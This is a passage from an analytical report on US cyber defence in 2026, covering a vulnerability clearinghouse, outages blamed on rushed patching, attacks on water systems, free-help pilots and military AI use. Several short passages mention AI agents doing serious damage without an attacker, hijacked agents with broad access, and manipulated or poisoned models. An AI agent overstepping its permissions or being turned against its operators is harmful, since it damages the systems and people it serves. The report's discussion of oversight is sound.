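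The workload may be smaller than the critics fear, because Lorenc expects most finders to keep going straight to the company or maintainer responsible for the software. He sees the clearinghouse as a place for flaws that need national coordination. One example is the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool built into many commercial products. CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, partly because few vendors document the open-source code they use. If Gold Eagle handled only cases like that, CERT/CC would need far fewer analysts than it would to handle every finding from every model.

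Industry has also set up its own clearinghouses. IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena. Stamos said there was "no need for the government to step in", and Noah Ringler, who formerly worked on AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, saw no clear reason to create a new body instead of giving more resources to existing ones. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, still hopes to cooperate with Gold Eagle. The companies can probably handle ordinary reports without help, but they are less well placed to warn a water utility that hackers working for a foreign government are interested in its systems.

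### The danger of a single store

A database of serious, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Someone who stole it would not need a powerful AI model, because the reports explain how the attacks work.

In July an official told The Record that Gold Eagle's administrators were building a way to distribute information about vulnerabilities without exposing it. K&L Gates writes that the rules for institutions like SEI exist partly so that companies can entrust them with sensitive data. Those rules keep competitors from getting the data, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in. CISA's planned move to its own platform would also reduce the role of SEI, which was supposed to be the trusted custodian.

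The Treasury, which is responsible for Gold Eagle, has to deal with intrusions into its own systems. In November its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline after a cyber incident and extended filing deadlines, according to *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026). There is no sign that the incident affected Gold Eagle.

Luta Security recommends strict control over who can see what and a plan for when somebody breaks in. Removing the technical details of each flaw from the shared database as soon as the maintainer has them would further reduce the risk by keeping the database small. But coordinators need those details to recognize duplicates, so the government cannot avoid the risk entirely if it wants to sort reports centrally.

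The danger also depends on how widely Gold Eagle is used. If most finders report elsewhere, as Lorenc expects, a thief would get less, but the clearinghouse would also be less useful to defenders. Critics sometimes argue both that hardly anyone will use Gold Eagle and that its contents will be very valuable to hackers. Both could be true if participants send it only their most serious findings.

### The November outages

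In August, Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that patching "has to speed way up". In November, hurried patching caused problems in the US.

On Thursday, November 12, Microsoft's Outlook email failed for users in more than 70 countries. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide, its longest such stop since September 11, 2001. By the following Monday, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks had trouble accessing their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures for about 90 minutes. On Tuesday several Apple services failed and a classified NSA network went down, according to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026).

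Intelligence director Jay Clayton said he saw no sign of a cyberattack and blamed outages, including the one at the NSA, on security patches that followed the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks gave a similar explanation.

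On November 18 Clayton told a House committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related. He was presumably ruling out a common attacker, which is consistent with his explanation, because many organizations can break their own systems in the same week when all of them are rushing to install patches.

His explanation probably does not cover every case. Kuo writes that the affected companies and agencies blamed, among other things, a network upgrade, a router and a software release, none of which is necessarily related to security. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) more cautiously calls hurried patching a likely major factor and says the causes remain unclear. The evidence is good for the NSA and some of the banks, but much weaker for the grounded flights and Microsoft's email.

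Whatever caused each outage, the number of patches had grown. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that sells automated attack testing, told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without the full round of tests. These patches change components that everything else depends on, so a mistake can spread quickly. The journalist Nicole Perlroth called the week "just the opening chapter" and expects more such trouble, according to *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

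Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden who is now an investor, said that AI lets companies find ten times more vulnerabilities, and that some patches cause problems when companies install so many. Waiting to patch is also risky, because attackers are getting faster too. A sensible organization would install the few most urgent patches immediately and test the others properly, which requires the kind of ranking that Gold Eagle is supposed to provide.

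In July an official said that Gold Eagle's engineers would fix flaws in a way that reduced the risk for companies "absorbing" the repairs. November was an opportunity to show how, but there is no public evidence that Gold Eagle handled the PHP flaw or told operators which patches could wait. Officials have not said whether the clearinghouse was unable to help or was not involved.

### The missing results

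The July announcement said that intake had begun, but the government does not appear to have published any count of the vulnerabilities that Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped to fix. The clearinghouse's effect on security is therefore unknown.

Officials have good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but totals like the ones Anthropic publishes would be of little use to an attacker. Moussouris warned in August that without a baseline "nobody will ever know if this helped". Her company suggests measuring, before and after a program begins, the share of flaws fixed, the time to a patch and how often the same kind of bug returns. After November, it would make sense to also count the patches that broke something.

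Gold Eagle had been running for a month when she said this, so the best time to measure a baseline had passed. But VINCE has handled cases since 2020, and its records could probably still show how long repairs took before July. A comparison would have to account for changes in AI over the same months. Even a large number of fixed flaws would, on its own, be weak evidence of Gold Eagle's effect, because maintainers would have repaired many of them without a clearinghouse.

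## Free AI security help for water utilities and hospitals

Many small water utilities and rural hospitals have nobody with the time or training to install security patches, even though a clearinghouse can tell them that a patch exists. The White House has started two six-month pilots in which technology companies do some of this work for free. The first began in August 2026 for water systems in Texas, and the second in October for hospitals in South Carolina.

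### The July attacks on water utilities

In the last week of July, hackers disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Crews in Braham, an affected town of about 1,700 people, took the plant offline to look for the cause, and the city asked residents to save water while it drew on a reserve in a local tank. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

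The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes a "surprisingly simple" pattern in which many of the controllers were connected directly to a cellular modem, with no firewall between them and the internet. Utilities, equipment vendors and contractors all install such modems, so a utility may not know about all the ones it has.

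Once they reached a controller, the attackers changed its password to lock out the operators or changed its network address to disconnect it. CISA said this had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, and that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists flooding and loss of pressure, which can endanger health by letting untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organization found altered controller files at several of its sites. Resetting the password would not fix this, because the altered instructions would stay in the controller. State officials said the affected systems had kept operating safely and that they knew of no effects on public health.

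The size of the campaign is uncertain. The FBI first reported at least seven affected states, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later raised the number. Alger (2026), in *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month*, names Alabama, Michigan, New Jersey and South Dakota along with Minnesota. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in July. Most of these systems were controllers, and one utility can have several, so attackers may have targeted fewer than 100 utilities. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas later mentioned 30 water systems in 12 states, but that figure must be too low because Minnesota alone had more than 30.

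As described, the attacks did not require a frontier model. An AI agent could search for exposed controllers faster than a person, but a person with basic tools could have carried out the same attacks. CISA's main advice was the ordinary precaution of taking the controllers off the public internet.

### The suspected link to Iran

By July 31, US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definite conclusion, several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The suspicion was reasonable because the United States and Iran had been in a military conflict for five months, and in April the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FBI, CISA and the NSA had jointly warned water systems about an earlier campaign by hackers affiliated with Iran.

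President Trump rejected the idea that Iran was responsible. He blamed Minnesota's officials, whom he called "grossly incompetent", and said that Iran had bigger problems. *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (Schneier, 2026) questioned his explanation, since six other states had also been hacked. Weak security may explain why an attack succeeded, but it isn't evidence of who carried it out.

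In late August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain. A few days later, Abbott spoke of "an Iranian-backed cyberattack", which went further than the public evidence supported. Iran is the most likely suspect, but the case against it rests mostly on statements by officials who have not published their evidence. A utility with an exposed controller needs to fix it whoever was responsible, because ordinary criminals can reach it too.

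### Watershed 250 in Texas

*White House to soon launch water provider cyber protection program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the plans for a water pilot on August 26, five days before the launch. The White House had been working on the pilot, Project Watershed 250, for months, although the timing made it look like a response to the July attacks. ONCD and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency created in 2025, oversee the pilot, and the EPA and CISA are federal partners.

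#### Who can take part

The pilot is for water and wastewater utilities in Texas, with an emphasis on rural ones, according to MeriTalk. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* invites interested operators, vendors and researchers to email the agency. It sets no size limit or deadline and does not explain how the agency will choose among applicants.

That choice will matter, because Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater treatment facilities. The teams would have to assess about 400 a week to cover each of them once within six months, so the pilot can probably reach only a small fraction. The utilities that write in may also be the ones that already pay attention to security, which would make the results look better than those of a program that had to reach everyone.

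#### The companies and their services

Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies that provide services: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Reflection AI, Abnormal AI, Parsons, Fortinet, Forescout, Tenable, Zscaler and Dragos. Dragos specializes in industrial systems, the kind of equipment the July attackers targeted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list, although OpenAI offers its models to water systems through its own program, Daybreak for America.

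Much of the help comes from human specialists, who attack a utility's defenses the way a hacker would (red teaming) and then help harden its systems. Texas Cyber Command also promises "comprehensive cyber assessments" and "hands-on remediation support", meaning help with repairs. Cairncross said that the utilities' own defenders would get AI tools as well, but officials' public descriptions do not specify which models those tools use or what they do in a treatment plant. AI could help with work that a small utility never gets to, such as checking the settings of every connected device or sorting alarms. Letting an AI tool probe the controllers would be riskier, because old industrial equipment sometimes fails when it receives unexpected data.

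#### What happens after a flaw is found

The repair depends on where the flaw is. If an assessment finds a controller connected to an open modem, a technician can disconnect it or put it behind a firewall, change the password and compare its program with a clean copy. A flaw in the controller's software takes longer to fix. The manufacturer has to write a patch, and the utility has to find a time to stop the pump and install the patch. If the manufacturer no longer supports the device, the utility has to replace it. Officials have promised help with repairs but have not said who would pay for new equipment, or who would check a year later that a fix was still in place.

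A finding at one utility could help many others. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar networks because outside companies had set them up. If a contractor has installed the same insecure modem at 40 Texas utilities, assessing one utility could lead to repairs at all 40, as long as someone informs the others. Texas Cyber Command plans to map vulnerabilities across the whole sector, which could be more valuable than the individual assessments.

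#### A voluntary program with no published results

The Biden administration tried to require cybersecurity audits of water utilities, but the EPA withdrew the rule after some Republican-led states challenged it in court, according to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*. A voluntary program with a willing governor avoids that legal fight, but it cannot help a utility that ignores it. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that support for stricter oversight and more money was growing after the July attacks.

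Free help for water utilities was not new either. In April the EPA was already offering them free assessments, training and technical assistance. The Cyber Readiness Institute had also run a pilot for utilities. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, which reports on the pilot, repeats an intelligence warning that far too many utilities have outdated software, poor passwords and control systems exposed to the internet. Watershed 250 could add a good deal if its specialists stay long enough to fix these weaknesses, but another survey that finds them would add little.

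Kate DiEmidio, a vice president at Dragos, told Axios that the program puts expertise "directly into the hands of the operators who need them most." Her company takes part, so she has a reason to praise it. Cairncross said at the launch that the pilot aimed to "find out what works" and then expand to other states. The pilot reached its halfway point at the end of November, but there is no published count of the utilities enrolled, the flaws found or the flaws fixed. Without those numbers, nobody outside the program can tell whether an expansion would be justified.

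Utilities elsewhere do not have to wait for that decision. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, November 2026) describes a separate new group that helps rural utilities find free support.

### Project Lifeline 250 in South Carolina

In late July, hackers attacked AnMed, a nonprofit health system in South Carolina, which had to fall back on emergency procedures and divert patients, according to HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks*. Ten of its facilities were still closed a week later, Hughes (2026) reports in *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*. In 2025, health care had a record 804 large breaches, which affected more than 140 million people.

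Cairncross launched Project Lifeline 250 in South Carolina on October 26. ONCD runs the six-month pilot with the Department of Health and Human Services, and the state's police and critical infrastructure protection program also take part. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) lists Abnormal AI, Cisco, Cyera, Microsoft, Rilian Partners, Trellix and Zscaler among the companies providing free services. Abnormal AI, Microsoft and Zscaler are also in the Texas pilot.

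The companies are supposed to defend the hospitals' networks, as in Texas, but the hospital pilot also prepares for attacks that succeed. After an initial incident, the partners are supposed to bring in physical backup devices so the hospital can keep providing critical care. This is sensible because an attack can put lives at risk without affecting any medical device, for example if a hospital loses its records and scheduling for a week or has to send patients to another hospital many miles away.

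Lifeline's plans for repairs also go further than Watershed's. Cairncross said that the project would identify high-risk and outdated devices "and replace them". Replacement is often the only real fix for a machine whose manufacturer no longer writes patches. But medical equipment can be very expensive, and he did not say how many devices the partners would replace or who would buy them. For problems other than old devices, officials have not described how the project would get them fixed once they are found.

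Cyera contributes by finding where a hospital keeps patient data and who can access it. Its chief executive, Yotam Segev, argued that a hospital that knows this could "reduce the leverage behind ransomware". His argument is reasonable because criminals often steal records and threaten to publish them. A hospital can delete copies it does not need and cut off accounts that should not have access, though it would still have to get its systems running again after an attack.

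Cairncross did not mention AI when describing the hospital project, although some of the companies use it in their products. Backup devices and newer machines do not depend on AI, and they may well help a rural hospital more than access to a frontier model would.

The pilot is for rural hospitals in the state, but no published figure shows how many will take part. *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (Greenville Business Magazine, 2026) identifies one of them, in the town of Newberry. The pilot has no published results, which is less surprising than in Texas because it had run for only about six weeks by early December. It should end in late April 2027. The partners also plan to evaluate which tools would suit nationwide use, according to *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026).

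ONCD has not said what happens when the two pilots end. Experts told Connecticut Public (2024) that the Biden White House's earlier program for rural hospitals overlooked flaws in third-party software and the need to hire people to monitor systems on site. The services announced for Lifeline do not include a permanent employee either, so a hospital could have better equipment in May but still lack staff to monitor its alarms.

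Starks also points out that ONCD had so far worked with, or publicly discussed working with, only Republican-led states. Two pilots are too few to prove favoritism, and ONCD may have had other reasons for choosing these states. Texas has its own cyber command, and AnMed in South Carolina had just been attacked. Still, Democratic-led Minnesota would have been an obvious place for a water pilot, and the president's remarks about its government cannot have made cooperation easier. Expanding to states led by both parties would settle the question of favoritism.

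### Cairncross on AI in critical infrastructure

On September 29, between the two launches, Cairncross spoke at an event held by USTelecom, a trade association for telecommunications companies. He said that the government was working with operators to get AI models "deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" and that he believed this was going well. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports no figures from him on how many operators had such models or what they had achieved.

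Cairncross also advised chief executives to keep track of the AI agents in their own systems and supply chains, including who has authorization, what each agent may access and where it is running. This was good advice, though not a rule. Anyone who takes over an agent with broad access can use that access, and OpenAI's accident in July showed that agents can do serious damage without an attacker. An agent that reads alarm logs at a water plant, for example, does not need permission to change the speed of a pump.

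The advice is much easier for a telephone company to follow than for a town's water department, which may have one technician and no list of the software its contractors use. Companies in the pilots will be adding AI tools at organizations like that water department. It would make sense for them to give each utility or hospital a list of the agents they have installed and each agent's permissions, and to remove any agents that nobody will supervise after the pilot.

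Cairncross said another priority was incentives to replace aging systems that manufacturers no longer support. He did not say who would pay for the incentives.

### Donated services or federal money

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a different plan on September 21 in response to the attacks on water facilities. His AI Cyber Defense Act (H.R. 10519) would create a CISA program that gives operators free access to AI and technical help. Two Republicans, Don Bacon of Nebraska and Zach Nunn of Iowa, and two Democrats, Hillary Scholten of Michigan and Greg Landsman of Ohio, cosponsored it. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes the bill and reports the criticism that the Texas pilot depends on voluntary help from companies and has no significant budget.

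| | Watershed 250 | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Running since August 31, 2026 | Bill introduced September 21, 2026 |
| Run by | ONCD and Texas Cyber Command | CISA |
| Who can apply | Water and wastewater utilities in Texas | Operators of any kind of critical infrastructure, nationwide |
| Priority | Emphasis on rural utilities | Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators |
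| Help | Assessments, red teaming, AI tools and help with repairs | AI that the government buys, and technical assistance |
| Who pays | Companies donate their services | Up to $100 million in federal money, if Congress appropriates it |
| Duration | Six months | 2027 to 2031 |

Because it relies on donations, Watershed 250 could start about a month after the Minnesota attacks, without waiting for Congress. It gives small utilities access to specialists they could not afford, and if a tool proves useless in a treatment plant, the government has not paid for it. The pilot also has some indirect public funding, because Texas gave its cyber command $135 million, though that money is for protecting state and local systems in general.

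But the companies decide how much they give and for how long. They also have a commercial interest in utilities getting used to their products, and may later charge a town for a free tool it has come to depend on. A company that offers its own product for a test is also unlikely to recommend a cheaper one or say that none is needed. Texas Cyber Command could reduce these problems by publishing what each service would cost after the pilot and having someone with no product to sell judge the results.

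Gottheimer argues for public money because many communities cannot pay for the AI they need. "It's expensive to bring the AI in to analyze your system," he said. Anthropic searched OpenBSD for flaws for less than $20,000, which is cheap by corporate standards but a lot for a small town's water department. A federal program would also let the government choose the tools and let operators plan for several years. But finding much of what went wrong in July did not require an expensive model. In August, CISA published a free guide on how organizations can look for their own exposed equipment.

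The funding is also small for the number of operators it would cover. Spread evenly over five years, $100 million is $20 million a year. If all of it went to Texas's public water systems, each would get about $2,700 a year, and the bill covers every kind of critical infrastructure in the country. The rule that small, rural and public operators come first is therefore essential, but even with it, CISA would have to turn many of them down or give each very little.

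Congress would also have to pass the bill and then appropriate the money separately, so operators cannot count on any of it yet. CISA would need enough staff to run the program, which it may not have after the administration's cuts to the agency.

The two approaches could complement each other. The Texas pilot could show which services make a difference before CISA spends anything, and federal money could sustain the useful ones after the companies leave. The evidence so far favors public money in the long term, because a utility needs security for as long as it operates. But the bill's main provision covers AI and technical assistance, not new controllers or permanent staff. Either program might give a utility an excellent AI analysis of equipment that is too old to patch, but the utility might still be unable to afford a replacement.

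## AI defenses in the government's own networks

Federal agencies share some problems with the utilities and hospitals in the pilots, including outdated equipment, too few specialists and incomplete lists of their own machines. But the White House can order its agencies to act, which it can't do with a town's water department. Civilian and military agencies now use AI to find vulnerabilities, but they are more hesitant to let it act against intruders.

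### The gaps that agencies found in March

In January, acting federal security chief Michael Duffy gathered more than 60 specialists from civilian agencies to discuss how they would handle faster and larger attacks. He concluded that agencies could no longer respond to a massive incident by exchanging emails, phone calls and PDF files. FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’* (2026) reports that officials were also choosing a few security tasks to try AI on, so that if a pilot succeeded at one agency, others could adopt it.

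On March 11, five days after the White House published its cyber strategy, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) brought agency security leaders together with technology companies. OMB's official summary, *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that agencies had much to fix before AI could help them. They were uneven at basic tasks such as controlling who can log in, maintaining safe settings and keeping track of their machines, and an AI tool cannot defend a machine it has no record of.

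Another obstacle was that each agency keeps its own security records, so an intruder who tries three departments may look like three minor incidents. Participants wanted AI tools that work across the agencies' separate systems, and did not think one central database would solve the problem. This approach avoids putting all the records in one place for attackers to steal, but the agencies have to agree on who may see what.

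Procurement rules slow agencies down too. Before an agency can use a new system, the system has to go through a security review and an official has to grant it an "authority to operate". If the review takes a year, an AI model may be obsolete by the time the agency can use it. Participants favored continuous authorization, in which the agency keeps monitoring a system instead of relying on occasional full reviews. This is a sensible way to keep up with AI, but it works only if agencies monitor their systems well, and many had yet to master that basic task.

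Participants wanted people to keep overseeing AI tools and warned that the tools bring their own risks. Attackers can manipulate a model or corrupt its data, and a model can become less accurate as the network around it changes. OMB recommends testing and constant monitoring, but its summary contains no deadlines or budget. OMB also says agencies have made "meaningful progress" but gives no figures. The companies at the meeting demonstrated their products and had an interest in faster purchasing, although the conclusion that agencies should fix the basics first does little to promote AI sales.

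### How CISA got access to Mythos

CISA, the agency responsible for civilian networks, was not among the recipients when Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview in April. The company had briefed CISA on what the model could do, Axios reported, but other parts of the government were already using it. Banks and software companies were also using it to search their own code.

Agencies needed guidance on Mythos as well as access to it. On June 10, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported that agency technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks. A day later, Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported that officials had considered having CISA scan federal networks on behalf of all agencies. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos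 Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA received full access at about that time, but that ONCD had still not set clear terms for using the model.

Such terms matter because a scan produces a list of ways to break into government systems. Somebody has to decide which systems CISA may examine, who may read the results and how quickly the owner of a flawed system must fix it. Without clear rules, agencies might refuse to hand over their code or let the findings circulate too widely.

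By early July, a CISA team that tests security across the government was using Mythos to search agencies' code for vulnerabilities. Two people familiar with the work told Reuters that the team had found a large number of them (*US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the flaws were, so the number of findings is weak evidence of how much safer the government has become.

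The confirmed work is also narrower than the network scanning that officials had discussed. Searching stored code can reveal mistakes in software that agencies wrote themselves, but it would miss a badly configured server or a flaw in a commercial product whose code the agency does not have. However, CISA can order these agencies to make repairs, which Gold Eagle cannot do. If the team passes on its most urgent findings and CISA enforces deadlines, many of those findings should lead to patches.

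#### Fewer people to handle more findings

CISA got this new tool after losing many of the staff who could act on its results. The agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's budget for 2027 proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs, about a quarter of those remaining. In the spring, CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for essential work. If these figures are right, the hires would replace about a fifth of the staff who left, and Congress could still approve further cuts.

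The losses include CISA's chief AI officer, who left in 2025 and whom the agency had not replaced by late May. Michael Daniel, the White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said that CISA normally tells policymakers how threats are changing but now lacks "the bench strength" to do so. An industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game." One reason for the cuts is political. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director's statement that the 2020 election was the most secure ever held.

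Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, so returning it to its old size would not necessarily restore the country's security. AI can also do some of the work of the people who left. A small team with Mythos can probably find more flaws than a much larger team without it. But CISA faces the same bottleneck as Gold Eagle, and the cuts leave it fewer people to get the flaws fixed.

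### Frontier models on classified networks

The military and the intelligence agencies started earlier. The NSA was using Mythos by April, and in June iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) reported that the model had found flaws in some of the government's most protected networks. It was unclear whether an attacker could have exploited them immediately. Many classified systems have no ordinary connection to the internet, so an outsider would usually need another way in first. A spy, or an attacker controlling a compromised device inside the network, might still be able to exploit the flaws.

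That isolation also makes it harder to use AI for defense. Analysts cannot send secret data to a model on a company's servers, so the government needs a copy of the model, and computers powerful enough to run it, inside the protected network. Staff then have to test and bring in every new version, so the models on these networks can easily fall behind the ones the public uses.

General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, set up a joint task force to speed up the deployment of AI on top-secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, summarizing a Politico report, says he announced it in an internal email after Mythos and similar models from OpenAI appeared. A Cyber Command officer leads the group, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. The task force is separate from the White House AI task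 force led by intelligence director Jay Clayton.

The group's job is to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. Charles Moore, a former deputy head of Cyber Command, called it a necessity because AI is becoming essential for detecting threats, ranking vulnerabilities and making faster decisions. He was talking about attack as well as defense. The task force has not published a list of the models it has installed, and much of its work will probably stay secret, so outsiders know little about what it has achieved.

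#### The presidential memo of June 5

President Trump turned faster adoption into a general instruction in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and gave defense and intelligence agencies until October 3 to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly obtain the best models from several vendors. By the same date, the NSA and others had to:

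- develop partnerships to help AI companies protect their models from theft;
- propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security;
- write basic security rules for the agencies' own AI systems;
- start exchanging data and models that several agencies could use.

Another group of officials had until September 3 to plan secure computing centers and a range for testing AI, subject to funding.

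These tasks address real weaknesses. For example, common test methods could keep agencies from each examining the same model separately. But the memo itself provides no money. Part of the policy is also in a classified annex, so the public cannot easily check whether agencies met the deadlines.

The memo's most contentious passage requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a model the military depends on or substantially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year, for instance to test a model or share information about threats, but must report it to two of the president's advisers. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects the policies to become requirements in government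 contracts.

The demand for control is reasonable for network defense. A security team cannot rely on a model that might stop working during an attack because its maker disagrees with the mission. But the clause could also discourage a company from quickly fixing a dangerous fault if an official had to approve the change first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memo does make commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting those rights, though it leaves much of the detail to later rules.

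### The dispute over Anthropic

The memo's passage on control closely matches the government's dispute with Anthropic, though it does not name the company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused these restrictions and in February moved to cut the company off. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies. The Pentagon also wanted its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so the decision could affect security companies that build their software on Claude.

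A judge blocked the blacklisting in March. The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and each led to its own court case. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

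These decisions concern separate designations, so they do not directly contradict each other, and Anthropic's win in one case does not remove the label that the other court upheld. On October 13, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). As of mid-November, the September ruling still stood.

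The majority's concern about influence is legitimate but not specific to Anthropic, since any company that updates a model or runs it on its own servers can change how the model behaves. If that is the danger, the contract terms in the June memo address it more precisely than excluding one supplier does. The government can reply that a supplier that has openly refused certain uses is more likely to interfere. That is a reason for caution with weapons, but a weak reason to give up a tool that finds flaws in the government's own code, because Anthropic has never objected to that use.

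Officials seem to have recognized this in practice. Axios reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos despite the blacklist, while government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. CISA, which is in a different department, also went ahead.

In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model because the White House restricted it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The government had worried that a company might switch off a model its defenders needed, but Anthropic did not make this decision.

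Cyber Command is trying to avoid depending on any one supplier. Its chief AI officer told Axios that it was building systems in which it could swap models regardless of vendor or country of origin, possibly including Chinese open-source models. This gives the command a fallback if a court ruling or an export control suddenly makes a model unavailable. But the replacement may react differently to the same alert, so the command would have to repeat its testing before trusting the new model with a live network. A Chinese model would also raise supply-chain questions at least as serious as those about Anthropic.

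### Project Griffin and the cost of acting automatically

The Army's Project Griffin deals with intruders already in the network, whereas models like Mythos mostly help defenders find flaws before an attack. Griffin grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on April 27, when 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike considered how to help the Army in a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than people could respond. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says that the service wanted to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days. But it did not publish the request for proposals for Griffin until August 20, almost four months after the exercise.

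The Army wants to build a system named IRON, short for Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. Its sensors already produce more data than analysts can read in time. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. AI agents collect alerts from many security tools almost as soon as they appear.
2. They compare each alert with other information to judge whether it is an attack or a false alarm.
3. If their confidence passes a threshold set by the Army, they choose a response.
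4. They send a command to security software that the Army already uses, such as Microsoft Defender, which carries it out.
5. They record the action in a service ticket so that people can check it later.

The possible responses include temporarily blocking traffic at the firewall, cutting an infected machine off from the network, and patching a vulnerability. The Army calls the system "autonomous", according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. But Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that the agents would respond together with a human, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged open legal and policy questions, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

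In some of the ARTEX intrusions, attackers gained extensive control in less than three hours, so an alert that waits until the next shift is of little use against them. An agent could disconnect the first infected computer within seconds, but it could also disconnect a healthy one by mistake just as quickly.

#### When the agent is wrong

An agent can be very accurate and still make many mistakes, because real attacks are rare compared with harmless events. Suppose, for illustration, that the Army's sensors produce one million alerts a day and that 100 of them come from intruders. An agent that recognizes 99% of the attacks and reacts wrongly to only 0.1% of the harmless alerts would respond to 99 attacks and take about 1,000 wrong actions, or about ten for every correct one.

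The Army could make the agent more cautious by raising the threshold. If it then reacted to only one in 100,000 harmless alerts, it would make about ten such mistakes a day. But it might also recognize only 80 of the 100 attacks, leaving 20 for human analysts who were already too busy. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and cutting off a clerk's laptop for an hour is much less serious than cutting off a headquarters during a battle.

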